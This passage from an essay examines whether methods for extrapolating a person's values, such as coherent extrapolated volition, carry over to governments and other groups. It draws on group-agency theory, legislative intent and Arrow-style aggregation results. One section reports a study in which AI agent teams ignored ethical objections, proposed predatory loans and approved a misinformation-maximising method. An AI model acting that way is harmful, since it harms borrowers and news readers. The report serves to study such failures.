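# Extrapolating the values of groups: why methods for learning what a person would want may fail for governments and other collectives

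## What does extrapolating values mean, and what does it assume about its subject?

Value extrapolation means working out what someone would want if they knew more, had longer to think and made fewer errors of reasoning. Moral philosophers developed the idea to say what is good for a person, which can differ from what that person currently wants. In the early 2000s, researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, took it up as a possible goal for machines far more capable than their makers. The idea is modeled on a single person. But governments, legislatures, firms and whole publics also announce aims and make choices, and an AI system that serves one of them needs some account of what that group wants. It is an open question whether a method designed for one person can provide that account.

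Value learning is a more modest relative of extrapolation. It means inferring what a subject wants from its choices, statements or feedback, so that an AI system can act on it. For example, a developer might show people two answers from a chatbot, ask which they prefer, and train the system to produce more of the preferred kind. Economists have long distinguished revealed preferences, the desires people act on when they choose, from ideal preferences, the ones they would have if they were rational and informed. IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, traces this distinction to Samuelson's work of 1948 and says that work on value alignment has concentrated on revealed preferences. Extrapolation aims at ideal preferences. A record of choices is a limited guide to these because it includes choices people made in ignorance, and a longer record will include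 more of them.

### Extrapolating one person

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a very simple case in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred faces two boxes, A and B, and one of them holds a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His request rests on a desire for the diamond and a false belief about where it is. If we correct the belief, keep the desire, and run his reasoning again, he asks for box B. Yudkowsky calls this corrected wish Fred's volition and the original request his decision. A helper who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. The only fact the helper has to add is which box holds the diamond, and this requires no view about whether diamonds are worth having.

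Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gave a more exact version two decades earlier. Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines a counterpart, A+, who knows everything about A's body, mind, history and surroundings, can imagine any of it vividly, and makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear fluids would soon make him feel better, and even less homesick. So Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though Lonnie finds them distasteful. On Railton's account, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his constitution and circumstances, which Lonnie-Plus can see, and not because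 Lonnie-Plus favours them.

Railton has the ideal self give advice, rather than serve as an example to copy, because the two selves have different needs. The ideal self, A+, wants no more information for himself because he already has it all, while the actual self, A, may need it badly. For example, a perfectly informed Lonnie has no reason to see a doctor, but the real Lonnie does. The philosopher Michael Smith draws the same distinction in *Ethics and the A Priori*, where he contrasts an "advice model" with an "example model" and rejects the second.

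Theories of this kind usually improve the person by adding knowledge, further thought and self-understanding. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's view, gives an example of each. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade, so you bring that because he would ask for it if he knew. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, believing his motives are kind, might stop if he saw how much he was driven by bitterness towards the people who wear them. It is easy to check what is in a refrigerator, but nobody has a comparable test for how much further thought is enough, or for which of a person's motives should overrule the others.

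Idealising the members of a group would not necessarily make them agree. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith argued that fully rational people would converge on the same desires. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, replied that Smith had not adequately justified his confidence in convergence, or his claim that reasons for action require it. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) conceded that his argument had failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, a utilitarian and a contractualist, who each examine the other's premises, find satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and settle into different views. To show that either had reasoned badly, Smith would already have to know which desires ideal reasoners share, which is what he had set out to prove. He has since tried to derive shared moral requirements from the nature of agency instead.

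### What the method takes for granted

All of these cases rely on four assumptions, which seem too obvious to state when the subject is a person. The first is that there is one subject, and the second is that the attitudes being extrapolated belong to that subject. The third is that those attitudes are coherent enough to start from, where coherence means that judgements do not contradict one another and preferences do not form cycles. The fourth is that the process of reflection counts as the subject's own, so that its conclusion is also the subject's.

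Each of them can fail for a person too.

Extrapolation assumes a single subject. In another of Yudkowsky's stories, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. This is a rationalisation, because Fred hates Steve. Fred also sincerely believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition because a Fred with less hatred in him would be horrified at the plan. Most readers will agree, but this treats one part of Fred as representing the whole, and that choice did not come from the kind of reasoning used in the box-and-diamond example.

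Infants are a problem for the second assumption. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's parents have the idea of the child growing into an adult human, but the child does not, so extrapolating the infant's own attitudes might produce a result no parent would accept. The problem is milder for competent adults, but it remains. Railton remarks that sampling people's preferences, or merely getting them to reflect, tends to change the preferences they express. Some of the preferences an inquirer finds may therefore result from the inquiry itself.

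People's preferences are often incoherent. Arbital describes a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and adds that experiments in behavioural economics produce such cycles. No ranking fits those choices. One can still help the diner by offering all three toppings at once and seeing which one the diner picks first, or by working out what the diner would ask for after learning about the cycle. If that request would vary widely with how one explains the cycle, Arbital advises falling back on something simpler, such as the diner's preference for pizza without poison, which certainly holds for any topping.

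Extrapolation also assumes that the reflection counts as the person's own. Yudkowsky observes that anybody can label a process "volition-extrapolating", even one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Realistic failures are harder to spot. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer and we want to extrapolate how he would write the code of a safe AI. He would first need years of education. Today's Fred might not recognise the man he became, and different histories would produce Freds who wrote different code. Railton sees a related difficulty, that giving someone so much information may disturb the psychology one hoped to measure. He takes this as grounds for caution about particular claims rather than for general scepticism, which seems fair for Lonnie and the milk but less obviously so for Fred and the code.

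So violating one of the four assumptions is not enough to show that a group differs in kind from a person. We also need to know how badly the assumption fails and whether the repairs that work for people still work for the group.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky uses the example of Fred to introduce coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), his proposal that an advanced AI act on what humanity would want after extrapolation, so far as those wishes agree. The AI would first model each person's mind in enough detail to estimate the effects of new knowledge, a year of sitting and thinking, or fifty years of growing up. Up to this point, CEV resembles Railton's idealisation applied to each of several billion people.

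CEV also requires the people in the extrapolation to have "grown up farther together", a condition with no counterpart in the story of Lonnie. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate human interactions as well as human minds, because people predictably influence one another, and some of that influence makes them kinder. Railton moves from one person to many differently. For him, moral rightness is what one would rationally approve, under full and vivid information, if the interests of everyone affected counted equally. Facts about each person fix that person's interests, and the weighing comes afterwards, whereas CEV makes a social process part of the extrapolation. Yudkowsky admits that social interaction is probably intractable to predict in the real world, "but no more so than individual volition". He gives no argument for this important comparison.

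He also names three ways in which an extrapolation can go badly, and illustrates two of them with bananas:

- Spread is unpredictability. There may be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you did not get it you would complain.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to your present self. At short distance you would readily agree, at medium distance you would agree after long education and argument, and at long distance you would find the result incomprehensible.

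Yudkowsky called these quantities ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they are useful for separating problems that people tend to confuse. For example, a parliament's future decisions might be very hard to predict even though its present aims contain no contradiction. In CEV the quantities also limit what the AI may do. As any of the three grows, the case for acting weakens faster than the case for holding back. If our remote descendants would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot follow, that is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky holds human helpers to a stricter limit. They should go no further than the friend they are helping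 would readily agree to. He would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested.

Yudkowsky uses "coherent" to mean strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong disagreement from others. People who are each perfectly consistent could score very low on this if they wanted different things. What he calls "muddle" is closer to incoherence in the ordinary sense. He accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing in particular, and he forbids the AI to manufacture agreement. In Arbital's version, the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes coincide, as they presumably do on not being killed by a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and should not intervene where they differ, as on pizza toppings.

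Writers on alignment still dispute the proposal. *Position* (2026), which favours aligning AI with human aspirations over human flaws, accepts the move from actual to idealised wishes. It objects that CEV still defines correctness as what humanity would want, so its designers would have to solve the whole extrapolation problem. It proposes minimum standards of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no extrapolated wish may override. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint, and its target is a messy collection of actors with many different goals.

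### Which collectives

Humanity as a whole is an unusual group for an AI to serve. The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* complains that alignment researchers tend to picture either a single user or all 7.8 billion people, and skip the groups in between. Those groups differ widely from one another.

A government here means a set of offices and procedures. Ministers and officials come and go while the powers and duties of their posts remain, and rules settle who may decide what. A legislature has a definite list of members. They work through an agenda, which is a set of questions in a certain order, and vote under an aggregation rule, which turns their views into one view for the group. A public is a population whose members have opinions, but between elections it has no procedure of its own for reaching a collective one, so pollsters and parties fill the gap with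 methods they choose themselves. A firm has owners, a board and managers, usually a narrower purpose than a government's, and members who can leave. Humanity has no offices and no vote. Yudkowsky speaks of a "population volition", but he means a statistical aggregate, and he warns that a solution which suits the aggregate may not match the best decision of any individual, or even the best vote of any real electorate.

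These distinctions are easy to lose in ordinary speech. "Britain wants lower emissions" might refer to the cabinet's policy, to a statute Parliament passed years ago, or to what most residents tell pollsters, and the three can conflict. Extrapolating a group's values therefore requires deciding whose wish is in question, which nobody had to do with Fred. Even after that decision, three questions remain. Does the group have values of its own, or only members who have values? What would extrapolating them involve, when there is no single mind to give the extra knowledge to? And could the same group, with the same starting views and information, end up wanting something different if it took its questions in a different order?

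## Does a government have values of its own?

People often speak of governments as if they had minds, as when newspapers report that Paris is worried or that Congress wants lower drug prices. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take this. Realists about group agency think some groups form beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members. Eliminativists think only the members have beliefs and goals, and that talk of a group's attitudes is shorthand at best. The disagreement affects where value extrapolation should begin. If a government has values of its own, an adviser could in principle correct and develop them, as Railton's ideal adviser does for the thirsty traveller. If it has none, the adviser can work only with the values of the people in it.

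Eliminativism seems right about loosely defined groups such as social classes. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), the philosopher Philip Pettit quotes Anthony Quinton, who held that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws just means that all or most industrial workers are. Eliminativism is harder to accept about a court or a company, whose official position may differ from what most of its members think.

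### Groups that have to be consistent

Pettit argues that groups with a declared purpose are a special case because they have to enforce consistency on their collective judgements, and can't just leave each member to be consistent. He calls this collectivizing reason. Members who pursue a purpose together have to agree on judgements about how to pursue it, usually through discussion, and these judgements build up into a record. Eventually the group faces a new question to which only one answer is consistent with that record. A fresh majority vote may produce a different answer, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. A group that always votes afresh will therefore sometimes contradict itself. It will then pursue its purpose badly, and neither members nor outsiders will take it seriously.

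Pettit's example, which ignores borrowing, is a political party. In March the members vote not to raise taxes if they win office. In June they vote to raise defence spending. In September they have to decide whether to raise other spending too. A majority may well be in favour, even though each member's preferred budget balances. If the majority gets its way, the party will have promised to spend more on everything without raising taxes, and Pettit expects the electorate to laugh at it. So the party will usually let its decisions of March and June settle the matter, whatever the majority wants in September.

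At that point the party's position differs from that of most of its members, and a group can differ even more from its members than this. Pettit describes an employee-owned company whose workers vote separately on each of the reasons for giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They let those votes decide, and the company commits itself to giving up the pay rise, although every employee would have voted against doing so. This is a problem for Quinton's analysis, because no employee held the attitude on which the company now acts. Pettit infers that the company is a subject distinct from its employees. He also calls such groups persons, because they avow judgements in public and other people can hold them to those judgements.

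He doesn't think there is anything mysterious about this. If you copied every member, with their judgements and their willingness to follow a certain procedure, you would have copied the group's judgements too. He also admits that these group persons are "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". They have no perception or memory of their own, they can't hold beliefs to a degree, and they form views only on matters connected with their purpose.

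Those limits matter more for extrapolation than for Pettit's own argument. Railton's ideal adviser could draw on many facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration and homesickness. The kind of group Pettit describes has a record of commitments and a procedure for adding to it. One can make the record more consistent and give the voters better information, but it is unclear whether the group has any deeper wants that more knowledge would reveal.

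Pettit and the philosopher Christian List later turned this account into a set of conditions for group agency, which their critic Lars Moen sets out in *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021). Some member must be able to act on the group's behalf, the group's attitudes must be consistent with one another, and the group must reliably form true beliefs from the evidence it can get. The conditions come from Daniel Dennett's view that something is an agent if treating it as one is the best way to predict what it will do. Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer, as *Redundant Group Agency* explains (Moen 2019). Predicting the computer's next move from its circuits would take too long, so a sensible opponent assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win. List and Pettit think the same strategy works for parties, courts and legislatures.

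### Members who vote strategically

Moen accepts Dennett's test and argues that groups fail it, because their members are agents too, with plans of their own. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether to give a junior academic tenure, and agrees that a candidate must be both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks the candidate is both. The second thinks the research is good and the teaching poor, and the third thinks the reverse. If the committee votes on each criterion separately and lets the results decide, each criterion gets two votes out of three. The candidate gets tenure although two members are against it, and realists would call that decision the committee's own view.

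But the second member can foresee this. If he cares mainly about the outcome, he will also vote against the research, whatever he thinks of it, and the third member has the same reason to vote against the teaching. The committee then refuses tenure. Moen compares three rules that a committee might use to keep its judgements consistent, and finds that under all three it refuses tenure if the members care most about the decision, and grants it if they care most about having the committee adopt their views on research and teaching. So we can explain the result by what the members care about, without supposing that the group has a mind of its own.

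Strategic voting can also leave a group with a belief that none of its members holds. In another of Moen's examples, three members of a party must decide whether to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. All three believe that emissions cause global warming, but two oppose the cuts on other grounds. The party derives its policy from votes on the reasons for it, so these two vote against every reason for the cuts, including the claim that emissions cause warming. The party then officially denies something that all its members believe. Someone who treated the party as an agent would look for an excuse for its error, such as poor evidence, and wouldn't find one.

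This case is awkward for value extrapolation. Yudkowsky's helper improves Fred's request by correcting his false belief about which box holds the diamond. The party's record also expresses a false belief, but none of its members holds it, so sending them every published climate study would not change how the party votes.

No reasonable voting rule short of dictatorship removes the opportunity for strategic voting, so List and Pettit look to members' motives instead. They suggest that a group might develop an ethos in which members approve of honest votes and disapprove of strategic ones. Moen replies that this requires members to know one another's real opinions, to want one another's approval, and to receive it for being honest. He doubts the last condition, because when strategic voting produces the result that most members wanted, most of them have little reason to disapprove.

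I think Moen is right about committees like these, but the members in his examples vote on the reasons and the conclusion together, so they can see exactly how one will affect the other. Pettit's party voted on taxes in March without knowing what it would have to decide in September, so a member who wanted to vote tactically would have had to predict the agenda six months ahead. Politicians do some of this, and they certainly worry about precedents. But a body that has existed for decades has far more on its record than any faction could have planned, and its present members still have to be consistent with that record or explain why they aren't. Strategic voting therefore seems to me a stronger objection to realism about a single meeting than to realism about a long-lived institution.

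Moen also leaves open the possibility that we are right to hold groups responsible for what they do. A government can owe money or break a treaty even if treating it as an agent doesn't help predict its behaviour. That is enough to sue it, but we learn little from this about what the government would want on reflection.

### What did Congress intend?

American lawyers have argued about a version of this question for about a century, because courts have to say what Congress meant by its statutes. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to stop using the armed forces in hostilities within sixty days unless, among other things, Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks that declaration satisfies the condition permanently. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, points out that readers rule out this interpretation only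 because they understand that Congress was trying to limit the president's power to fight without its approval. So interpreting the words seems to require attributing a purpose to Congress.

Sceptics doubt that a legislature has a single intention. In 1930 the legal scholar Max Radin called the chance that several hundred legislators had exactly the same situations in mind "infinitesimally small". The best-known version of the doubt is the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's 1992 argument that Congress is a "they", not an "it". As Doerfler summarises him, Shepsle had two main grounds. First, majority preferences may form a cycle, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, in which case the result may depend on who controlled the agenda. Second, legislators who vote for the same bill may want different things from it. One may support a health policy because she expects it to work, and another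 because he expects it to fail quietly while giving him something to show voters. The second ground would apply even if majority preferences never formed a cycle.

Some replies try to show that Congress is less chaotic than this suggests. Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey argued that nobody observes the predicted instability in Congress, although Shepsle and Barry Weingast had already pointed out that procedure can hide cycles in the underlying preferences. In *Legislative Intent*, three political economists writing jointly as McNollgast also look for an answer in how legislators organise their work. The linguist Timothy Grinsell observed instead that one person's judgements can also form a cycle when the person applies a word such as "healthy" that combines several criteria. We don't conclude that the person has no intentions. If Grinsell is right, the mere possibility of cycles doesn't distinguish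 Congress from Fred.

Doerfler agrees with Shepsle's conclusion but thinks Shepsle and most of his critics were arguing about the wrong thing, because they assumed that a group has an intention if its members' intentions somehow add up. Doerfler denies that this is enough. For example, two strangers may each intend to walk through a park, and do so side by side, without intending to walk together. The members also don't have to agree on the details. If two friends intend to take a trip together, and one leaves the destination to the other, they can share an intention to go somewhere that one of them has never thought about. Similarly, a company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its staff have never heard of, because they have left such matters to the general counsel.

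On this account, Congress lacks the delegation found in a company, whose members share an intention to let the general counsel run its legal strategy. Doerfler argues that members of Congress share no intention to treat a bill's sponsors as authorities on what it means, and have no way to reconcile a committee's intentions with those of the people who drafted later amendments. He accepts that Congress acts as one body when it votes, since its members all intend to enact the text together if enough of them vote yes. Beyond that, he thinks Congress has few intentions, if any.

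Evidence could help settle the dispute when it is put this way. *Good Intentions*, an article in the Houston Law Review, describes how members who know little about a subject take their cue from the committees that specialise in it. This looks like a kind of delegation, but Doerfler needs members to agree that a bill means whatever the committee thinks it means. I can follow a friend's advice on how to vote without agreeing with my friend about what the proposal means.

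Party discipline may give Congress more of a common purpose. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2020), in *The Issue Dynamics of Congressional Capacity*, report that the two parties in Congress now vote more cohesively, and more differently from each other, than at any earlier time in its history. Party leaders also have more ways to enforce discipline and control the agenda. This arguably makes the slogan that Congress is a "they", not an "it", out of date. The majority party chooses committee leaders for their loyalty to its line, has them draft some bills and bypasses them on others. What these leaders write about a bill they were trusted to draft would then be decent evidence of what the coalition behind the bill wanted.

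That is a better answer to Doerfler than to Shepsle. Choosing loyal drafters and keeping the power to bypass them comes close to the delegation he says is missing. But cohesive voting doesn't show that the members had the same reasons, since party discipline may make people with different reasons vote alike. The intention would also belong to the winning coalition, while the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, including the members who voted no.

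Doerfler proposes that courts keep talking about legislative intent but treat it as a useful fiction. If Mary is holding a twig in a game of cops and robbers, the children can truly say, within the game, that she has a gun. Likewise, a judge may pretend that a statute had a single author and ask what that author would have meant by it. This resembles the approach of textualists, who read statutes by the ordinary sense of their words and often doubt that legislatures have intentions. Manning (2015) cites the judges Antonin Scalia and Frank Easterbrook among those who questioned collective intent. Ten years earlier, in a passage Doerfler quotes, John Manning had proposed asking what a reasonable person familiar with the relevant conventions would take the enacted words to mean.

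When a statute can be read in more than one way, textualists give more weight to the wording, partly because it may record a compromise that no side would have written alone. Purposivists give more weight to the policy behind the statute because they think legislatures pass laws to carry out policies. Each side relies on a view of what legislatures are for and what courts may do. If legislative intent is a fiction, interpreters have no actual intention to discover and need such a view to choose a reading. Anyone who tried to extrapolate what Congress "really" wanted would need one too.

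All this leads me to expect that group agency comes in degrees and varies by subject within a single institution. Congress may have a collective intention to enact a text but none about what a clause in it means. It may also have had less of a common purpose in 1970 than it has now, under the same Constitution. Pettit distinguishes integrated groups, which enforce consistency in their own views, from aggregates, which don't. His example of an aggregate is a populace in which majorities tell pollsters that they want lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. He says we may criticise a party for holding that combination of views, but not the populace, because it has no means of checking its opinions against each other. But the features that make a group integrated, such as a shared purpose, a respected record and trusted delegates, all come in degrees.

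### Who speaks for a government?

The executive looks more like an agent than a legislature does, since it has a head, a chain of command and people whose job is to carry out decisions. Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, published as an article in 1969 and a book in 1971, is the best-known argument that this appearance can mislead. Allison compared three models of government. In the first, a government is one rational actor. In the second, its behaviour is the output of large organisations following their routines. In the third, policy results from bargaining among officials who hold different posts and see different sides of a problem. On the third model, the blockade of Cuba emerged from an argument among military chiefs, diplomats and the president's advisers, who had different stakes, and it need not have been anyone's plan from the start. Critics have replied that a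 president appoints many of these people and can overrule all of them. That is a fair point about a blockade, but it applies less well to the thousands of decisions a president never sees.

Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, defended nearly the opposite view in 2004. He argued that states are persons at least in the sense that they are intentional systems, to which we can attribute beliefs and desires without reducing these to those of individuals. He was less confident that states resemble organisms, and least confident that they could be conscious.

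Allison and Wendt can both be right, because they answer different questions. A diplomat predicting what a neighbouring state will do next year may do well to treat it as a single actor with stable interests, because she only needs a pattern that holds. Extrapolation also requires the pattern to come from values that further thought could improve. If it comes from a balance between the army and the treasury, new information might only give one of them a better argument against the other.

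List and Pettit require that someone be able to act on the group's behalf, and governments usually meet this condition by having different officials act on different matters. Under the law of treaties, a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister can commit the state without showing special authorization. A finance minister can present a budget, and a government lawyer can settle a case. But the authority to commit a government on some matter doesn't include the authority to say what it values. If an AI system asked a defence minister what the government most wanted, the minister would have a stake in the answer, and on Allison's account, giving it would be another move in the bargaining. In the case of autocracies, Moen notes that a group governed by a dictator isn't an agent in its own right, since its attitudes are just the dictator's. Extrapolating its values would mean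 extrapolating one person's, and we would still have to ask why that person's values should count as the country's.

Elections often change a government's aims while leaving much else in place, including debts, treaties, statutes and most of the civil service. Pettit says that nobody could take seriously a group that dealt with every inconsistency by renouncing its past commitments. Yet elections exist partly so that new ministers can renounce their predecessors' policies. By Pettit's standard, then, a democratic state is a fairly good agent when it repays its debts and a poor one when it sets education policy. A person who changes her mind after reflection can usually say what changed it, but a government may change its mind after an election only because different people are in office, without having learned anything.

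### Teams made from a single model

Allison's officials disagree partly because they hold different jobs, but they are also different people. To separate the effect of the job from that of the person, one would have to fill every office with the same person. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with AI in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of these researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They gave the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, each with its own role, and compared the results.

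In ten of the twelve tasks, a simulated client asked a consultancy for a business proposal, and agents playing managers, specialists and interns worked on it by email. The researchers based these scenarios on conduct that US federal agencies had acted against, so behaving badly could be profitable. The other two tasks were for a software team with a project manager and several coders. One was to recommend news articles that would get as many views as possible, from a collection in which false stories drew more views. The other was to choose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. A separate model graded the consultancy's proposals on business value and on how well they followed ethical principles adapted from those Anthropic publishes for Claude. For the software tasks, the ethics score depended on how much misinformation the system recommended or how many sepsis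 cases it missed.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. The gap was very large in a scenario where a regional bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. In a blog post, Shen and colleagues report that on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent said targeting the bank's most profitable customers would be predatory, and proposed a financial health programme instead. The team proposed to find customers in low-income areas and offer them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically.

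Single agents refused to do the work more often than teams did, but this explains only about a fifth of their lead on ethics. On the original seven-point scale, Shen and colleagues found that single agents led by 2.92 points, and by 2.27 after they removed the refusals. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams. These raters gave the single agents an average of 0.72 for ethics and the teams 0.38, so the gap wasn't just an artifact of the grading model.

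The transcripts suggest how it happened. Managers divided up the work, and agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, did it without thinking about the proposal as a whole. When some agents raised ethical objections by email, others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent asked another to approve a method that maximised misinformation. The second agent agreed, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

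The effect varied by model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the consultancy and nearly vanished in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both scored low. Varying the size and structure of the consultancy across 90 versions made little difference. All of these models now have successors, and the Opus 4.5 results suggest that those may behave differently.

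I don't think the study supports the conclusion that the teams had acquired values of their own. They didn't overrule their members to keep their commitments consistent, as Pettit's party does, and their members didn't vote tactically to get their way, as those of Moen's committee do. Instead, the objections got lost, so a group can act against what its members would do alone without having any view of its own that explains the difference. Anyone who inferred the bank consultancy's values from its proposal would conclude that it favored predatory lending, which the same model rejected when it was given the whole problem.

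The study does not measure how far human institutions depart from their members' values. Shen and colleagues see a resemblance between their results and familiar failures in human organisations, but leave the comparison to later work. Their teams worked on one task at a time, each designed to set profit against ethics, and the agents had no careers or past commitments to protect. An official whose colleagues stop copying her into emails can resign, complain to a legislator or call a journalist. But a mortgage or the hope of promotion may discourage her from doing so. The gap between a real ministry's values and those of its members could therefore be smaller or larger than the gap in these teams.

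## Can a group be inconsistent when every member is consistent?

The AI teams that wrote the bank's proposal went wrong because objections got lost between colleagues. But a group's combined view can be inconsistent even when no objections are lost and every member reasons without error, votes honestly and listens to the others. Extrapolation has to start from reasonably coherent attitudes, so it matters how and how often groups become inconsistent.

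### A choice with no winner

Suppose a cabinet of three ministers has to help a town that keeps flooding. It can build a barrier, relocate the residents, or compensate them after each flood. Each minister has a clear ranking of these options.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Barrier | Relocation | Compensation |
| Environment | Relocation | Compensation | Barrier |
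| Housing | Compensation | Barrier | Relocation |

They compare the options two at a time.

| Vote | Winner | Ministers in favour | Minister against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier or relocation | Barrier, 2–1 | Finance, Housing | Environment |
| Relocation or compensation | Relocation, 2–1 | Finance, Environment | Housing |
| Compensation or barrier | Compensation, 2–1 | Environment, Housing | Finance |

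The cabinet prefers the barrier to relocation, relocation to compensation, and compensation to the barrier. Whatever it chooses, two of the three ministers would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern, now called a Condorcet cycle, in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) points out, any one of the voters could simply choose the outcome they think best, but the group has no best outcome to choose. Even an adviser who knew all three rankings perfectly couldn't say which option the cabinet wanted most.

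### Majorities that contradict one another

Now suppose the cabinet only has to decide whether to build the barrier. All three ministers agree that they should build it (R) exactly when the flood risk is high (P) and a barrier would work (Q).

| Minister | P: the flood risk is high | Q: a barrier would work | R: build the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Environment | Yes | No | No |
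| Housing | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister applies the test correctly, but the majority line fails it. The cabinet thinks that the risk is high and that a barrier would work, but it refuses to build one. This can happen because the two majorities share only one member, Finance, whose vote alone is not enough for a majority on R.

Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma. His employee-owned company and Moen's tenure committee both faced it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described it in courts in 1986, and List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, mentions a similar example from 1921. The US Supreme Court faced it in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). A prisoner had confessed to a fellow inmate, a paid FBI informant who offered to protect him from other prisoners if he told the truth. Five of the nine justices thought the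 confession was coerced, and five thought that using it at his trial had not been harmless. Together these findings required a new trial, but only four justices accepted both. Justice Kennedy, who did not think the confession was coerced, accepted the majority's finding that it was, so the prisoner got a new trial.

Majority voting can produce inconsistent results when an agenda contains three or more claims that can't all be true together but would be compatible if any one were dropped. P, Q and "don't build" form such a set, as do "the barrier is better than relocation", "relocation is better than compensation" and "compensation is better than the barrier". List uses this parallel to show that Condorcet's cycle is a special case of the same problem.

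### What the theorems rule out

Perhaps the cabinet just needs a better rule than majority voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could turn any set of individual rankings into a ranking for the group. His theorem, in its modern form, has five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is itself a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
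- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences the group must share whatever everyone else prefers.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow's theorem states that when a group of two or more people faces three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs of options meets every condition except social ordering.

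The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking, violates the independence condition. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of voters rank three candidates A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, a hundred such voters give B 140 points and A 120. But A wins by 160 to 140 if the minority moves C to the bottom and ranks the candidates B, A, C. The group's ranking of A and B reverses, although no voter has changed their mind about those two.

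A supporter of the Borda count could reply that the minority's original ranking suggests they strongly preferred B to A, because it put C between them. Arrow didn't want rules to use such evidence, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's strength of preference to another's. Rules that compare strengths of preference can escape his theorem, but they need a common scale for different people's preferences.

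Another critic, the economist James Buchanan, asked why a group should have a ranking at all, since individuals are the ones who rank options. Arrow answered that without a ranking, the group's choice could depend on the order in which it compared the options.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved a similar theorem for yes-or-no judgements. They assume that each member's judgements are complete, which means that for every claim on the agenda the member accepts either it or its denial. The judgements are also consistent and deductively closed, so that members accept whatever follows from what they already accept. List and Pettit ask for a rule that produces group judgements with the same three properties and meets three conditions:

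- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of such individual judgements.
- Anonymity: it matters how many members hold a view, but not which members they are.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and the same pattern of support leads to the same verdict whatever the claim is about.

No such rule exists if the agenda contains two independent claims, their conjunction, and the denials of all three. The cabinet's agenda meets this condition because R is equivalent to "P and Q".

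The ministers' votes are enough to prove it. P, Q and "don't build" have two supporters each. Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the cabinet to accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together imply that it should build. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "build", which implies P, and it has rejected P. This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires unanimity or lets the smaller side win.

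The same argument works for larger groups. If we add ministers in pairs, one who accepts P, Q and R and one who rejects all three, the three levels of support stay equal. In a group with an even number of members, "build" and "don't build" can have equal support. The rule must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

### What each way out costs

Real cabinets still reach decisions, so they must give up at least one of these conditions. Giving up different conditions leads to different results for the same three ministers.

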